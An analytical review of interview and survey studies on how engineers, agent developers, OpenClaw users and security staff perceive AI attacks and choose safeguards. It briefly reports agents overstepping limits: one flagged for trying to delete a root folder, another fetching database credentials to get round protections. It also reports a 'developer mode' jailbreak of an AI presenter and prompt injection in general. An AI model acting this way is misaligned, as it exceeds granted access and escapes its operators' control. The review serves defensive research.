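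Some of the confusion may have come from the vocabulary. When asked about backdoors, one participant talked about malicious Python modules. Bieringer and colleagues had meant backdoors inside a neural network, but he was using the word in its usual security sense, and his concern was a real one. The participants also distinguished between the two kinds of threat. They accepted ordinary attacks as a fact of life but tended to doubt that anyone would attack their models. About half questioned whether a real attacker would have the motive or the ability. One, who worked in medicine, couldn't see what anybody would gain by fooling his company's model.

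That doubt was partly reasonable. One participant in cybersecurity had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit semi-automated fraud, but not by using the systematic methods that researchers describe. Another participant, whose company let users upload images, dismissed poisoning because "we have not observed that much yet". He was drawing on real evidence, but a company could easily fail to notice poisoning.

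#### Safeguards that nobody installed as safeguards

Participants' defences matched their beliefs better for ordinary security than for machine learning. Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned a defence, and all 13 named a conventional one, such as encryption, passwords or sandboxing. Eight also mentioned a measure that would make the model harder to attack, but they had often introduced it for another purpose.

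Five participants described human review of data or results, but only two saw that this made an attack more difficult. Three used explainable models, which show how they reached a prediction, but only one did so for protection. Some companies regularly retrained their models to improve accuracy, which can also make attacks harder.

An auditor who listed these companies' safeguards would therefore get a misleading idea of what their engineers believed. Some of the safeguards did protect against attacks, but the companies had adopted them for accuracy or convenience. That protection may also be fragile, because a company that employs human reviewers only for quality may replace them with an automated check to save money, without considering that they also defend against poisoning.

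One participant, who worked in computational linguistics, said that his team could make little use of generated text because people might try to manipulate it. The team therefore left out a useful feature. This is one of the few examples in the study of a belief about attacks on machine learning determining what a team built.

#### Whole workflows instead of single models

The engineers also described how models fit into larger workflows and products, which researchers tended to overlook. Academic papers usually attacked or defended one model in isolation. Eleven of the 15 participants described a sequence of steps, and six described several uses of machine learning or several pipelines within one project. Five placed the model inside a larger product, with its own infrastructure and maintenance problems.

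This broader view is probably better for choosing safeguards, since a weakness in one component may not matter if another component compensates for it. A poisoned image, for example, does no harm if a reviewer removes it before training. However, some participants who thought about the whole system struggled to say what an attacker would do to it. One replied, "It's like everywhere. Internal threats, external threats." That answer is hard to dispute but too vague to help an engineer design a safeguard.

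Knowing more didn't reliably help. One participant who rated his own knowledge of these attacks highly seemed to think that poisoning applied only to neural networks. Another reported no knowledge of security but correctly described how somebody could steal his company's model. In a sample of 15 people, these are anecdotes, but they are consistent with Wash and Rader's warning about treating security knowledge as a single quantity.

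### Missing tools and other people's jobs

Four of Bieringer and colleagues' participants saw attacks on machine learning as someone else's responsibility. One called them a "concern of the other teams", and another thought the main weakness was that a client's systems might be compromised. These answers could be mistaken beliefs about the threat or accurate descriptions of how the company divided its work. If another team is in charge of security, an engineer can understand poisoning and still have no authority to address it.

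Two other interview studies examined these obstacles more closely. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, including both those who built machine learning systems and those who secured them. The interviewees worried most about poisoning and model theft, but 25 of the 28 organisations said they didn't have the right tools to secure their systems. Security teams had long had products that scan code for known flaws and procedures for responding to a break-in, but they had little comparable for a model that had been secretly poisoned.

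Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) took the title of their paper, *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, from an interviewee. They noted that people usually blamed missing defences on a lack of knowledge, and they interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers to find other causes. Lack of education was one cause, but employers also lacked interest and rewarded other goals, and practitioners couldn't assess their own risk well enough to base a decision on it.

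These findings weaken the argument that safeguards are missing because of what engineers believe. A data scientist whose manager measures accuracy has a reason to neglect poisoning, however well she understands it. Beliefs still matter indirectly, because somebody chose to measure accuracy and put security in another department, perhaps assuming that a model needs no protection of its own. Neither study traced such decisions to the people who made them.

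The questions researchers ask also influence the explanations they get. Bieringer and colleagues asked engineers to draw threats and produced a study of mental models, while Mink and colleagues asked what prevented defences and produced a list of barriers, many of them organisational. Both accounts can be true of the same company. Interviews can reveal arguments that a survey designer might not think to include, such as the idea that backups are unnecessary against thieves, but they can't establish how often such an argument determines what people do. Someone may have skipped the backup out of laziness and thought of the reason only when asked.

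Interviews can change the beliefs they are meant to record. After their interviews with Bieringer and colleagues, some participants said the conversation had made them more aware of attacks on machine learning, and many asked how to defend against particular ones. Nobody checked whether they later installed any defenses. Later researchers have asked similar questions of people who build AI agents. These systems can do more damage than a misclassified image, and their safeguards more often involve a visible choice about what the system may do.

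## How product teams at IBM ranked and treated agent risks

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team, about AI agents they were building for human users. Customer support and information technology were the most common uses, with seven products each. All 35 had already tried to reduce risks in a product, so they had probably thought more about risk than the machine learning engineers in the earlier studies. They still judged risks largely by their effect on the product, and often reduced risks by giving the agent less freedom.

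### The ranking exercise

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. They picked the three principles that concerned them most for their product from a list of eight, which included privacy, fairness and accountability, then rated how relevant the agent risks under those three were. The risks came from the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that two of the researchers had helped write. Lee and colleagues randomly chose five of the relevant risks and put them on an online whiteboard. In an interview of about an hour, the developer ranked the five by importance and explained the ranking.

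Leaks of confidential information ranked first on 13 of the 16 boards that included such a risk. Attacks on the tools and data that an agent relies on varied more in rank, coming first on two of ten boards and last on another two. "Misaligned actions", a category that includes deception in pursuit of a goal, appeared on only one board, in second place.

Only two developers chose "human-centred values", the principle under which the questionnaire listed misalignment. The other 33 had no chance to rank it, so its absence from their boards doesn't mean they dismissed it. The boards show how each developer compared five particular risks, but not which risks worried the whole group most. The developers' choice of principles is a slightly better guide to that. Twenty-four chose performance and testing, three chose human, social and environmental wellbeing, and two chose fairness. One of the three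 who chose wellbeing worked on a healthcare product and ranked the agent's effect on people's ability to think and choose for themselves above the other four risks, which included unauthorised use.

### What the developers noticed

Lee and colleagues also counted how many developers raised each concern in conversation. Nineteen of the 35 mentioned inaccuracy, 16 mentioned actions nobody could explain or trace, and 14 worried that the agent would leak personal or proprietary information. Ten mentioned attacks on connected resources or damage the agent might do to them. Eight mentioned policy violations, in which an agent breaks the rules its developers gave it. Only three mentioned unauthorised use, in which an attacker gains access to the agent or its components.

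These figures count the people who raised each topic when prompted with the principles they had chosen. They don't measure how often agents leaked data or broke rules, and a developer who never mentioned unauthorised use may have had other things to talk about.

Inaccuracy is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots because errors build up over a task. One developer set a minimum performance threshold of 80% for an IT agent, reasoning that an agent below it would be harming the system. Suppose the threshold applies to whole tasks, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps correctly is 0.95 to the power n, which is 81% for four steps, 77% for five and 60% for ten. The agent would therefore fall below the threshold on a five-step task, despite being 95% accurate on each step.

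The concern about policy violations relates closely to the difference between infrastructure and behavioural safeguards. Developers typically wrote an agent's policies into its prompt, including rules about user permissions and what the agent could share with outside tools. A rule in a prompt can read like a permission setting, but the model may not follow it. One developer who understood this said, "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints".

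Developers mostly described risks by their outcome, which can leave the cause unclear. IBM's cybersecurity team flagged one IT agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a machine. Lee and colleagues report this as an example of possible damage to resources. The agent might have made a mistake or gone further than its task required, and each would require a different change to its behaviour.

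### Why product risks came first

When developers explained their rankings, 14 mentioned how well the agent would do its task, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures after release, 11 regulation, and 9 the priorities of clients or the business. One said, "I view [risks] more as the pieces that would inhibit function." Another, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, treated made-up answers as intolerable because they could cost users heavily.

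Product teams face outside pressure to address these risks, because clients ask about data protection, regulators can impose fines, and users abandon slow or confusing products. But a product meeting may include nobody who speaks for the people whose jobs an agent might replace. Lee and colleagues note that job losses and privacy are among the public's main worries about AI, and suggest that developers may know about such harms but have few occasions to raise them at work.

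Leaks don't fit this account easily because developers ranked them so highly, but their reasons help explain the ranking. One developer put the exposure of personal data to outside tools first because "clients are always concerned" about it. That priority also benefits the people whose data the agent handles, but their protection is less dependable when no client asks for it. Another developer put off dealing with the exploitation of users' trust in an agent because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

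Developers also relied on their own judgment because they lacked guidance. Nine said that agents were too new to have established practices or clear responsibilities, and one described having "zero resources available". IBM had an AI ethics board and internal governance tools, but Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered agents. IBM's *Getting your organization ready to scale responsible agentic AI* also directs practitioners to a company white paper on agent risks. Either that developer had not seen such material, or it was too general to help with a particular product.

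IBM is one large company with clients in regulated industries, so its developers may think about compliance more than most. But a broader study found a similar order of priorities. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) combined 20 case studies with a survey of practitioners in 26 fields, from which it kept 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. Core technical performance was the top development priority for 38% of practitioners, compliance for 17% and governance for 3%. The teams interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security. IBM researchers took part in this study too, but most of the team worked elsewhere.

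### Drawing a bow-tie

In the last part of the IBM interview, each developer chose one risk from their list of five that their team had tried to reduce, and drew a bow-tie diagram of it. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the risk, and protective controls go between the risk and its consequences.

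Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which Lee and colleagues cite for the method, gives a manufacturing example in which the central event is a product that doesn't meet its requirements. One cause is a worker using the wrong material, which stickers on the materials help prevent. One consequence is an unhappy customer, which an inspection before the product leaves the warehouse makes less likely. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Creating BowTies* describes the central event as undesirable but recoverable, so there should still be something useful to do after it happens.

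Remarks from several IBM developers fit together into a bow-tie for a leak of confidential data. No single team drew this one, and some of the links between causes and controls are inferences:

| Side of the diagram | Cause or consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | Planted instructions divert the agent | Filters on what the agent receives |
| Before the leak | The agent puts figures from a confidential sales database into a web search | A rule against combining those two tools |
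| Before the leak | The agent fetches records that its user has no right to see | Permissions that match the user's own |
| Before the leak | The agent leaks data by a route nobody foresaw | None that the developers fully understand |
| After the leak | Nobody can work out what the agent did | A record of every step |
| After the leak | Users and clients lose trust | Traces that show what information the agent relied on |

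The protective side is weak. A record helps a team investigate a leak but can't undo it. Some developers made their agents' actions reversible, which would help after a mistaken change to a database but not after a customer's details had reached an outsider. The left-hand side is weak in a less obvious way, because a rule against combining two tools is an infrastructure safeguard only if ordinary software enforces it. If the rule is just a line in the agent's prompt, it is a behavioural safeguard.

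Koessler and Schuett warn that bow-tie diagrams assume a simple chain from cause to consequence and ignore interactions between causes and between controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that they assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual problem may not have. Seven of the IBM developers worried about errors that accumulate across an agent's components, which are hard to show in a bow-tie. For example, customer data could leak without any single component failing if a database correctly answers a query, a second component includes a customer's name in its summary of the answer, and a third sends that summary to an outside service.

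According to Koessler and Schuett, the method also tends to bring out what people already know rather than produce new knowledge. That suits an interview study, but it means a developer's bow-tie records their mental model more than it tests it. A specialist in catastrophic risk would fill in the same diagram differently. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) puts human loss of control over a powerful agent at the center of its example. The controls include limits on computing resources and internationally coordinated shutdown, neither of which a team building a customer support agent could arrange.

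### Safeguards that make an agent less of an agent

Lee and colleagues counted the controls that developers described:

| Safeguard | Developers | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, preset actions or restricted output | 15 | Freedom to find its own approach |
| Checks on whether actions and results are correct | 14 | Time and computing power |
| Filters on data going in and out | 11 | Any useful data that the filter removes |
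| Access control over data and tools | 9 | Reach |
| Narrowly defined tools and other limits on its surroundings | 8 | Room to improvise |
| Human confirmation or revision of its plans | 7 | The ability to finish a job alone |
| Easier or narrower tasks | 5 | Harder goals |

Fixed workflows, narrow tools, human confirmation and easier tasks all directly limit what distinguishes an agent from ordinary software. A developer could use several of these, so anywhere from 15 to all 35 developers used at least one. Access control has a similar effect, though Lee and colleagues classify it as a security measure.

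One team replaced a structured keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries for Jira, a system for tracking tasks and faults. The agent could handle more kinds of request, but its results were harder to repeat. By the time of the interview, the product was almost as structured as it had been originally, and the developer described the agent as a "predefined workflow".

Other companies made similar choices. Sixteen of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied used structured workflows, and 68% of the agents in their survey ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Only one case involved an agent that explored without such constraints, and it ran only in a sandbox. Teams set these limits mainly for reliability, and some limited the number of steps partly to keep response times down. Many of the limits also restrict what a hijacked agent could do. Once a better model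 made the agent reliable enough to work alone, a team might remove the limits and lose this protection without noticing, as with the companies that retrained their models only for accuracy.

Shorter tasks are attractive partly because errors accumulate with each step. If each step is 95% accurate, cutting a task from ten steps to five raises the chance of success from 60% to 77%, and the team has no new component to maintain. In principle, adding a checker can help more. If it catches four out of five errors and the agent then corrects them, accuracy per step rises to 99%, and a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time.

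But the checker is often another language model. Seventeen developers worried that controls were themselves inconsistent, and one said adding a checker meant "introducing another point of failure". A checker that shares the agent's blind spots will miss the errors that matter most, so the gain will be smaller than calculated.

Some safeguards block very little that a legitimate user would want. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail for an airline agent that can cancel tickets. The original tool needs only a ticket number, so the agent could cancel a stranger's booking. The guarded version also takes the user's identity and rejects the request unless the ticket belongs to that user. The agent can still choose its own steps and serve its own customer. This check is possible because the rule is simple and the necessary information is in a database. It is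 harder to write a rule for whether a summary reveals too much about a client.

Thirteen IBM developers said agents were too new for mature controls to exist. Some complained that the available controls worked for certain tools or tasks but not others. One had added a disclaimer about possible errors and called it "a crappy solution".

Research may not be filling these gaps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in production and 26 security plugins. It found that researchers pay little attention to the safeguards practitioners use, and that the approaches researchers favour remain undeployed. A developer could know the academic literature well and still have few ready-made tools to install.

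### What held safeguards back

Engineering effort was the most common obstacle, with 22 of the 35 developers mentioning it. A new guardrail can affect an agent's prompts, memory, tool permissions and communication with other components, and somebody has to update it as new attacks appear. Twelve developers said that safeguards reduced performance, ten said that they competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. Six said that extra checks made the agent less cost-efficient.

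These drawbacks were tangible, while the benefits of reducing a risk were abstract. A developer can count the weeks spent on a filter but not the leaks it prevents. The security chiefs defending their budgets had the same problem.

Pan and colleagues found a related pattern in practitioners' reasons for building agents. Among those with deployed agents, 80% cited higher productivity and only 12% cited risk mitigation. A team can time a task before and after introducing an agent, but showing that a risk has fallen takes much longer. Pan and colleagues asked about the benefits of agents rather than safeguards, but teams have to weigh risk reduction from either against gains that are easier to measure.

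The developers who worried about lost performance may still have given safety enough weight. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is", and wanted to give users useful abilities without letting them "shoot themselves in the foot". If a restriction removes the reason for using an agent, a team may be right to leave out the restriction, or to conclude that the task doesn't need an agent. The study can't show how often teams judged this correctly, because it recorded what developers said about the drawbacks of restrictions but didn't measure those drawbacks.

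Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks, either because another team had built the component or because they saw the problem as outside their job. One developer, who said "I'm the tech guy", considered regulatory problems the organisation's responsibility. Another knew that a different team's tool had a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority for them". The developer's own team lacked the authority to fix it, so they had to look for workarounds.

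IBM advises its customers to avoid this situation by putting no agent into production unless it is "registered, owned, observable and stoppable", according to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*. A named owner for the whole agent would help, but that person might still depend on components that other teams control. Senior managers report a similar problem. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, covered by IT-Online, two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

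### Higher priority for problems without a known fix

Nine developers considered how hard a risk would be to reduce. Lee and colleagues found that they tended to rank a risk higher when its remedy was poorly understood and lower when the remedy looked straightforward. Simply avoiding work with unclear benefits would not explain this pattern, since it should have put poorly understood problems last. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data first because an agent could leak the data in many unpredictable ways and the remedy was "not fully understood yet".

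The developers may have been ranking risks by how much work remained rather than by how dangerous they were. A serious risk with a reliable fix needs little further attention, so it can reasonably rank below a smaller risk that nobody knows how to handle. Fourteen developers also gave lower priority to risks they trusted the model, tools or architecture to handle, which is sensible if the trust is warranted. One developer ranked mistaken tool calls last because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore", yet ranked incomplete evaluation of the agent first. If the team's tests were incomplete, they may not have justified that confidence.

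Teams could also rank a risk highly on a whiteboard without taking engineers off other work to build a safeguard. The developer who ranked leaks first because the remedy was unclear also said that, with limited engineering capacity, the team had "prioritized other functionalities first".

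## What people who build or run agents alone protect against

The IBM developers could often point to another team responsible for a risk, but someone who builds an agent alone has no other team, and usually no compliance office or corporate client asking about data protection. For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers in China who had each built at least one agent outside a company. Their products included agents for healthcare, children's education and emotional support. Eight of the developers were students, and only one of the 28 had a background in security or privacy.

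### Harmful answers before attacks

These developers judged risks mainly by how they would affect users. Sixteen saw themselves as their users' peers and their work as a passion or an experiment. When the interviewers asked about security, many talked about the agent's answers. One worried that an educational agent would give wrong information, and another that a curious child would ask how to make a bomb. They also counted hallucination, in which a model makes up information, as a security problem.

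Zhang and colleagues call it a mistake to treat hallucination as a security risk, because they class it as a limitation of the model and reserve "security" for attacks. (Machine learning engineers in earlier interviews had confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins.) But a wrong answer from a healthcare agent can do serious harm whether or not it counts as a security problem. The bigger problem is that only one developer raised prompt injection without being asked about it, and he compared it to traditional database attacks, a comparison that Britain's NCSC warns against. The interviewers began with open questions, but even when they later named specific attacks, 11 developers did not know of risks such as model evasion.

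The paper describes developers as "blind" to such attacks, which seems too strong. It also reports that 16 of the 28 developers mentioned risks that appear in Google's security framework for AI, and that eight recognised that somebody could attack an agent, for example with a crafted message that extracts its stored knowledge. One described an AI presenter that began meowing after a viewer typed "developer mode" and told it that it was a cat and should meow 100 times.

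Another developer had noticed that an AI blocked from finishing a task might look for a way around the protections, for example by fetching database credentials from a local configuration file. This is the overeager behaviour in Anthropic's incident log, though he did not use the term. He also said he kept one class of data out of his code base so that the AI could not access it.

The developers' sources of information probably explain part of the pattern. The developers learned from social media, friends, AI chatbots and especially their own users. One interviewed parents before building an agent for children. Users notice an offensive answer but may not notice a theft, so a developer who relies on their feedback will hear far more about bad answers than about attacks. Five developers drew on earlier corporate jobs instead, and company training had taught one of them how to counter prompt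 injection.

### From beliefs to safeguards

The developers' safeguards mostly fit these beliefs. In the table below, the last column is an inference from how each practice works:

| What developers believed | What they did | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unpredictable and make things up | 10 used fixed workflows to restrict the agent | Anything an attacker can do within the workflow |
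| Protecting users' data is the developer's own duty | 13 made their own protections, such as anonymisation modules or encryption code | Data that flawed homemade code fails to protect |
| Security can wait until the product grows | 9 postponed the work | The data of early users |
| Platforms, or the users themselves, are responsible | 10 passed responsibility to them | Whatever each side expects the other to protect |
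| Users trust the developer personally | Some gave informal promises in place of a privacy policy | Data that an outsider can reach |

Zhang and colleagues made most of these links by matching themes across the interviews. They do not report, for example, whether the same developers passed on responsibility and skipped checks on outside services. The links are plausible, but nobody measured how strongly each belief affected each practice.

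Fixed workflows are the safeguard most clearly tied to a belief, because developers said they used them to control unreliable models. Thirty-six percent did so, close to the 43% of IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues found using fixed workflows, preset actions or restricted output. Developers seem to have chosen much the same safeguard whether or not they worked for a large company. Ease may also have played a part, since eight of the independent developers used low-code platforms, where a fixed sequence of steps may be the easiest thing to build.

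The developers were more confident about privacy than their practices justified. Fifteen acknowledged that data could leak, but they often thought their own involvement would prevent it. One said she took an active role, so "I would guarantee it has a safe storage." Yet 13 of the 28 admitted sending user data to outside services or storing it unencrypted. Unfortunately, the study gives a single figure for both practices. An agent that relies on a hosted model has to send it some data, but a developer can usually avoid storing data unencrypted.

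Personal promises make sense to someone who thinks the main threat to privacy is a dishonest developer. One team told users that it could technically read their data and promised to avoid doing so whenever possible. Its users were generally satisfied. The promise was honest and easy to make, but it restrains only the team, not an intruder or a model provider that keeps the data. A developer on the team said they had forgotten why they had no privacy policy and that perhaps such documents had seemed too formal. Developers also communicated with users through notices or consent forms, which 17 of them put in their apps.

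### Training, money and platforms

Several of these gaps would remain even if the developers had accurate beliefs. Nine cited a lack of time, money or computing power. Many could not run a model on their own machines, so they sent data to a large provider and hoped it would be safe there. Twenty-one rarely read a service's formal documents, such as its privacy policy, before connecting to it. One explained that she would need the service whatever the document said, so better information about the provider would hardly have changed her choice.

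The developers who wrote their own encryption code knew that data needed protecting and worked to protect it, but because they lacked training, they didn't know that specialised tools already existed. Only one of the 28 had heard of software that generates privacy policies. Thirteen described the platforms they built on as opaque, and 11 said their products received little or no legal or regulatory auditing, largely because they distributed them through informal groups instead of app stores.

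Postponing security is partly defensible. Building a safeguard takes about as much work for 20 users as for 20,000, while the expected harm grows with the number of users. A hobbyist with a handful of testers may reasonably fix the product first. But a leak harms each early user as much as each later one, and the developer who waits doesn't bear most of that harm.

Developers' beliefs explain more about whether they defend against prompt injection, because a developer who has never heard of it cannot deliberately defend against it. Platforms could still protect that developer's users. Zhang and colleagues suggest checks that stop an agent from going live if an essential security component is missing, and practice environments such as a mock email service with malicious instructions hidden in the messages.

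*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It examined software that people built by describing what they wanted to an AI, and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly deployed applications. The two most effective remedies were prompting for production-ready code and using an agent harness with stronger security. A platform can strengthen the harness for everybody, including users who don't know to ask for production-ready code.

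All 28 developers volunteered, 26 of them through posts on the Chinese social platforms Rednote and WeChat. Zhang and colleagues think volunteers may be more engaged than other independent developers. If so, the gaps among other developers could be wider. The figures are also self-reported. Regulation and habits of trust may differ outside China, though many of these developers used the same global AI services as developers elsewhere.

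### Risk as access already granted

People who run an agent on their own computer are themselves exposed to its mistakes. OpenClaw is an open-source agent of this kind that takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They used a language model to find first-person accounts and label each with the value at stake (such as security or affordability), the part of the agent involved, whether the value was met, and any outcome for the user. Their main sample had 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 described an outcome.

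About a tenth of the posts in the sample concerned what the agent could reach and who controlled that access. Of those posts, 2,425 described an outcome, most often exposure to risk (719 posts). Ma and colleagues found that the writers described access they had granted at setup rather than harm they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another found that any other user on the system could read the file containing OpenClaw's access tokens.

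The study is good evidence that some users think of risk as access, but despite its large sample, it is weaker evidence of how many do. The language model produced the counts, but the distinction between access and harm came from one researcher, who read 20 of the 719 posts and discussed the themes with colleagues. In a test sample, the model's outcome labels matched human coders' decisions 96% of the time, but agreement was less consistent for rare categories, and the coders had seen the model's labels before deciding.

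Limiting an agent's access is the obvious remedy if the danger lies in what it can reach. One user ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Another created a separate virtual machine for each agent, and a third used only locally run models for internal material. Limits like these on files, credentials and networks are infrastructure safeguards, so they protected these users even if the users misjudged what might go wrong. The Chinese developers who thought of risk as a bad answer had less reason to consider access.

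An agent's access may also be easier to picture than its behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that software practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were generally more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access.

Thinking in terms of access has drawbacks too. It gives people little reason to keep backups, which help when an agent misuses access it needs. A limit may also be weaker than its owner thinks. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) points out that a boundary on an agent could be a sandbox, a rule the model reads on every turn, or just a habit the user has picked up from watching it. And in posts about what the agent could do on its own, users kept widening its reach, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

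Setting a limit in advance also helps only if people don't have to make the same decision again later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some participants first wrote standing rules for spending, deleting and similar actions, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". Their blocking rate for the seven actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who judged every action as it came up. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. A separate virtual machine doesn't return decisions to the user in this way.

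### Defaults, skill and cost

OpenClaw's users may have learned to think about access from the product itself. Its security guide tells owners to be deliberate about who can talk to the agent, where it can act and what it can touch, and to start with the smallest access that works. But by default the agent can run commands on its host machine without asking for approval, which the guide calls "intentional UX", so owners who want tighter limits have to change the settings.

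OpenClaw is meant to run locally, but many owners left it reachable from the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted more than 21,000 such installations on 31 January 2026. The security firm SecurityScorecard later found 40,214, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* attributed to widespread misconfiguration. Techzine reported that the firm blamed a default setting that accepts connections from any network. One of the Reddit users also complained about this default. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, however, a regular installation accepts connections only from its own machine, and container images (ready-made packages for running software) are an exception. Both accounts could be right if many people used containers or an older version.

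*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 exposed installations by late March and lists misconfigured containers, cloud hosting and deliberate choice as causes. A scan that finds an open connection can't show which of these caused it or whether the owner knew.

Closing such a connection takes technical skill as well as an understanding of the danger. The Reddit user who complained about the default said owners had to restrict the network setting, turn on a sandbox, list forbidden tools and isolate the program from the rest of the system. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) argues that jargon stops many people from recognising the risks, and that others understand the remedy but lack the skill to apply it. Ma and colleagues recommend that agents ship with narrow access and let users widen it, though they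 caution that their data do not show this would have prevented an incident.

Of the posts that described an outcome, 6,955 were about money and other resources and only 1,026 were about exposure to risk. These are counts of posts, so one prolific writer could account for many of them. The writers were also early adopters with something to report. Someone who gave OpenClaw access to everything and never worried about it had little reason to post about access, so the study probably misses many of the people with the fewest safeguards.

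## How security staff rate agent threats against conventional ones

Professional security staff seem to think of agent risk much as OpenClaw's users often did, as access they have already granted. In surveys and interviews, they mostly describe agents as a new route to familiar problems, such as leaked data and accounts with too many permissions. Prompt injection is the main exception, and they disagree about how much it matters. It is less clear how they would rank agents against ransomware or phishing, because survey questions about these threats tend to differ.

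### What security operations staff fear and what they install

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to them. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Nine were security engineers, seven were analysts, six were managers or CISOs, and three were red teamers, who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. All had used language models.

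Participants listed possible uses for language models in a SOC, sketched a workflow around one of them, and then argued against their own design. Finally, they rated the impact and likelihood of five risks the researchers had chosen: hallucination, bias, over-reliance, data leakage and model drift, in which a model performs worse as conditions change. The questions covered language model tools in general, many of which only summarise or suggest, so only a few of the findings concern agents.

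Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. SOC staff in earlier studies mostly complained about false alarms, but these participants were more afraid that a tired or hurried analyst would accept a model's wrong verdict and miss a real intrusion. One CISO said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." About half blamed hallucinations on their own organisation's failure to give the model enough context. One manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious because it had no information about the normal routine.

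Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list because they wanted participants to rate consequences rather than methods of attack. Many participants raised it anyway, though only one of the 28 independent developers in China had mentioned it. One analyst said that an attacker could take over a model completely and that no reliable defence existed, which is close to the NCSC's view.

The findings relevant to agents concern permissions and automated action. The red teamers were especially worried about tools with powerful permissions. One red teamer had found a Copilot assistant that exposed every employee's salary because of a misconfiguration, a type of fault that predates AI assistants.

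Analysts disagreed about letting a model respond to an attack by itself. One thought it too risky, while another thought delay was riskier because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument depends on the action being easy to reverse, and a manager pointed out that wrongly isolating a critical server would disrupt the business. Most executives seem similarly cautious. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders. Only 22% would let agents take defensive actions without human approval, and 55% put the technology's reliability and maturity among the top three barriers to giving agents more autonomy.

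The SOC staff recommended several safeguards that they did not use:

| Safeguard | Support among participants | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving relevant internal records for the model with each question | Almost all suggested it | One participant used it |
| Training a model further on the SOC's own data | Suggested as a remedy for many problems | Nobody did it |
| Running models on the organisation's own machines | Almost all thought it would easily reduce leaks | 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services |
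| Human review of the model's output | Most wanted it | Standing practice, though a few admitted skipping it |
| Rules about what staff may enter | Most favoured organisational measures of this kind | One CISO said employees got round the rules by forwarding data to private email |
| Separate systems for each customer | Engineers and managers insisted on it | Already in place before language models arrived |

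The gap over cloud services may be smaller than it looks, because someone could use a commercial model to summarise public threat reports without giving it customers' logs. The gap over further training had little to do with beliefs, since participants thought training would help but lacked the data, money or expertise. One called it "disproportionate" for a team like his.

Participants found the measures against leaks easiest to adopt because they built on existing practice. A SOC that already separates its customers' data can do the same for a language model without a theory of how the model might fail. Retrieval and further training require new work, and most of the recommendations in those areas were not put into practice.

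The sample was mostly western European, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in language models. The ratings compare over-reliance only with the other four listed risks, so they don't show whether participants feared it more than prompt injection or ransomware.

### What Darktrace's 92% includes

*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (Darktrace, 2026), a much larger survey, reports that 92% of more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries were concerned about the effect of AI agents on security. Darktrace sells AI-based security software.

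The 92% seems to include people who were only slightly concerned. The report's breakdown suggests that about 45% were extremely or very concerned about agents and another 32% moderately so. BriefGlance's *Darktrace Finds 76% of Security Pros Worry About AI Agent Risks* gives 76% for the same survey, apparently by leaving out the slightly concerned. The report is also inconsistent about the cut-off. Its industry charts describe between 66% and 87% of respondents as "extremely or very concerned" about agents, which is hard to reconcile with 45% overall unless those charts also include moderate concern.

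Darktrace asked separately what worried people about AI use in general. Exposure of sensitive data came first at 61%, followed by violations of data security and privacy at 56%, misuse of AI tools at 51% and software vulnerabilities in those tools at 49%. Threats to the model itself, such as poisoning, worried 34%, and supply chain risks worried 23%. Apart from the references to AI, the top four concerns could apply equally to cloud storage.

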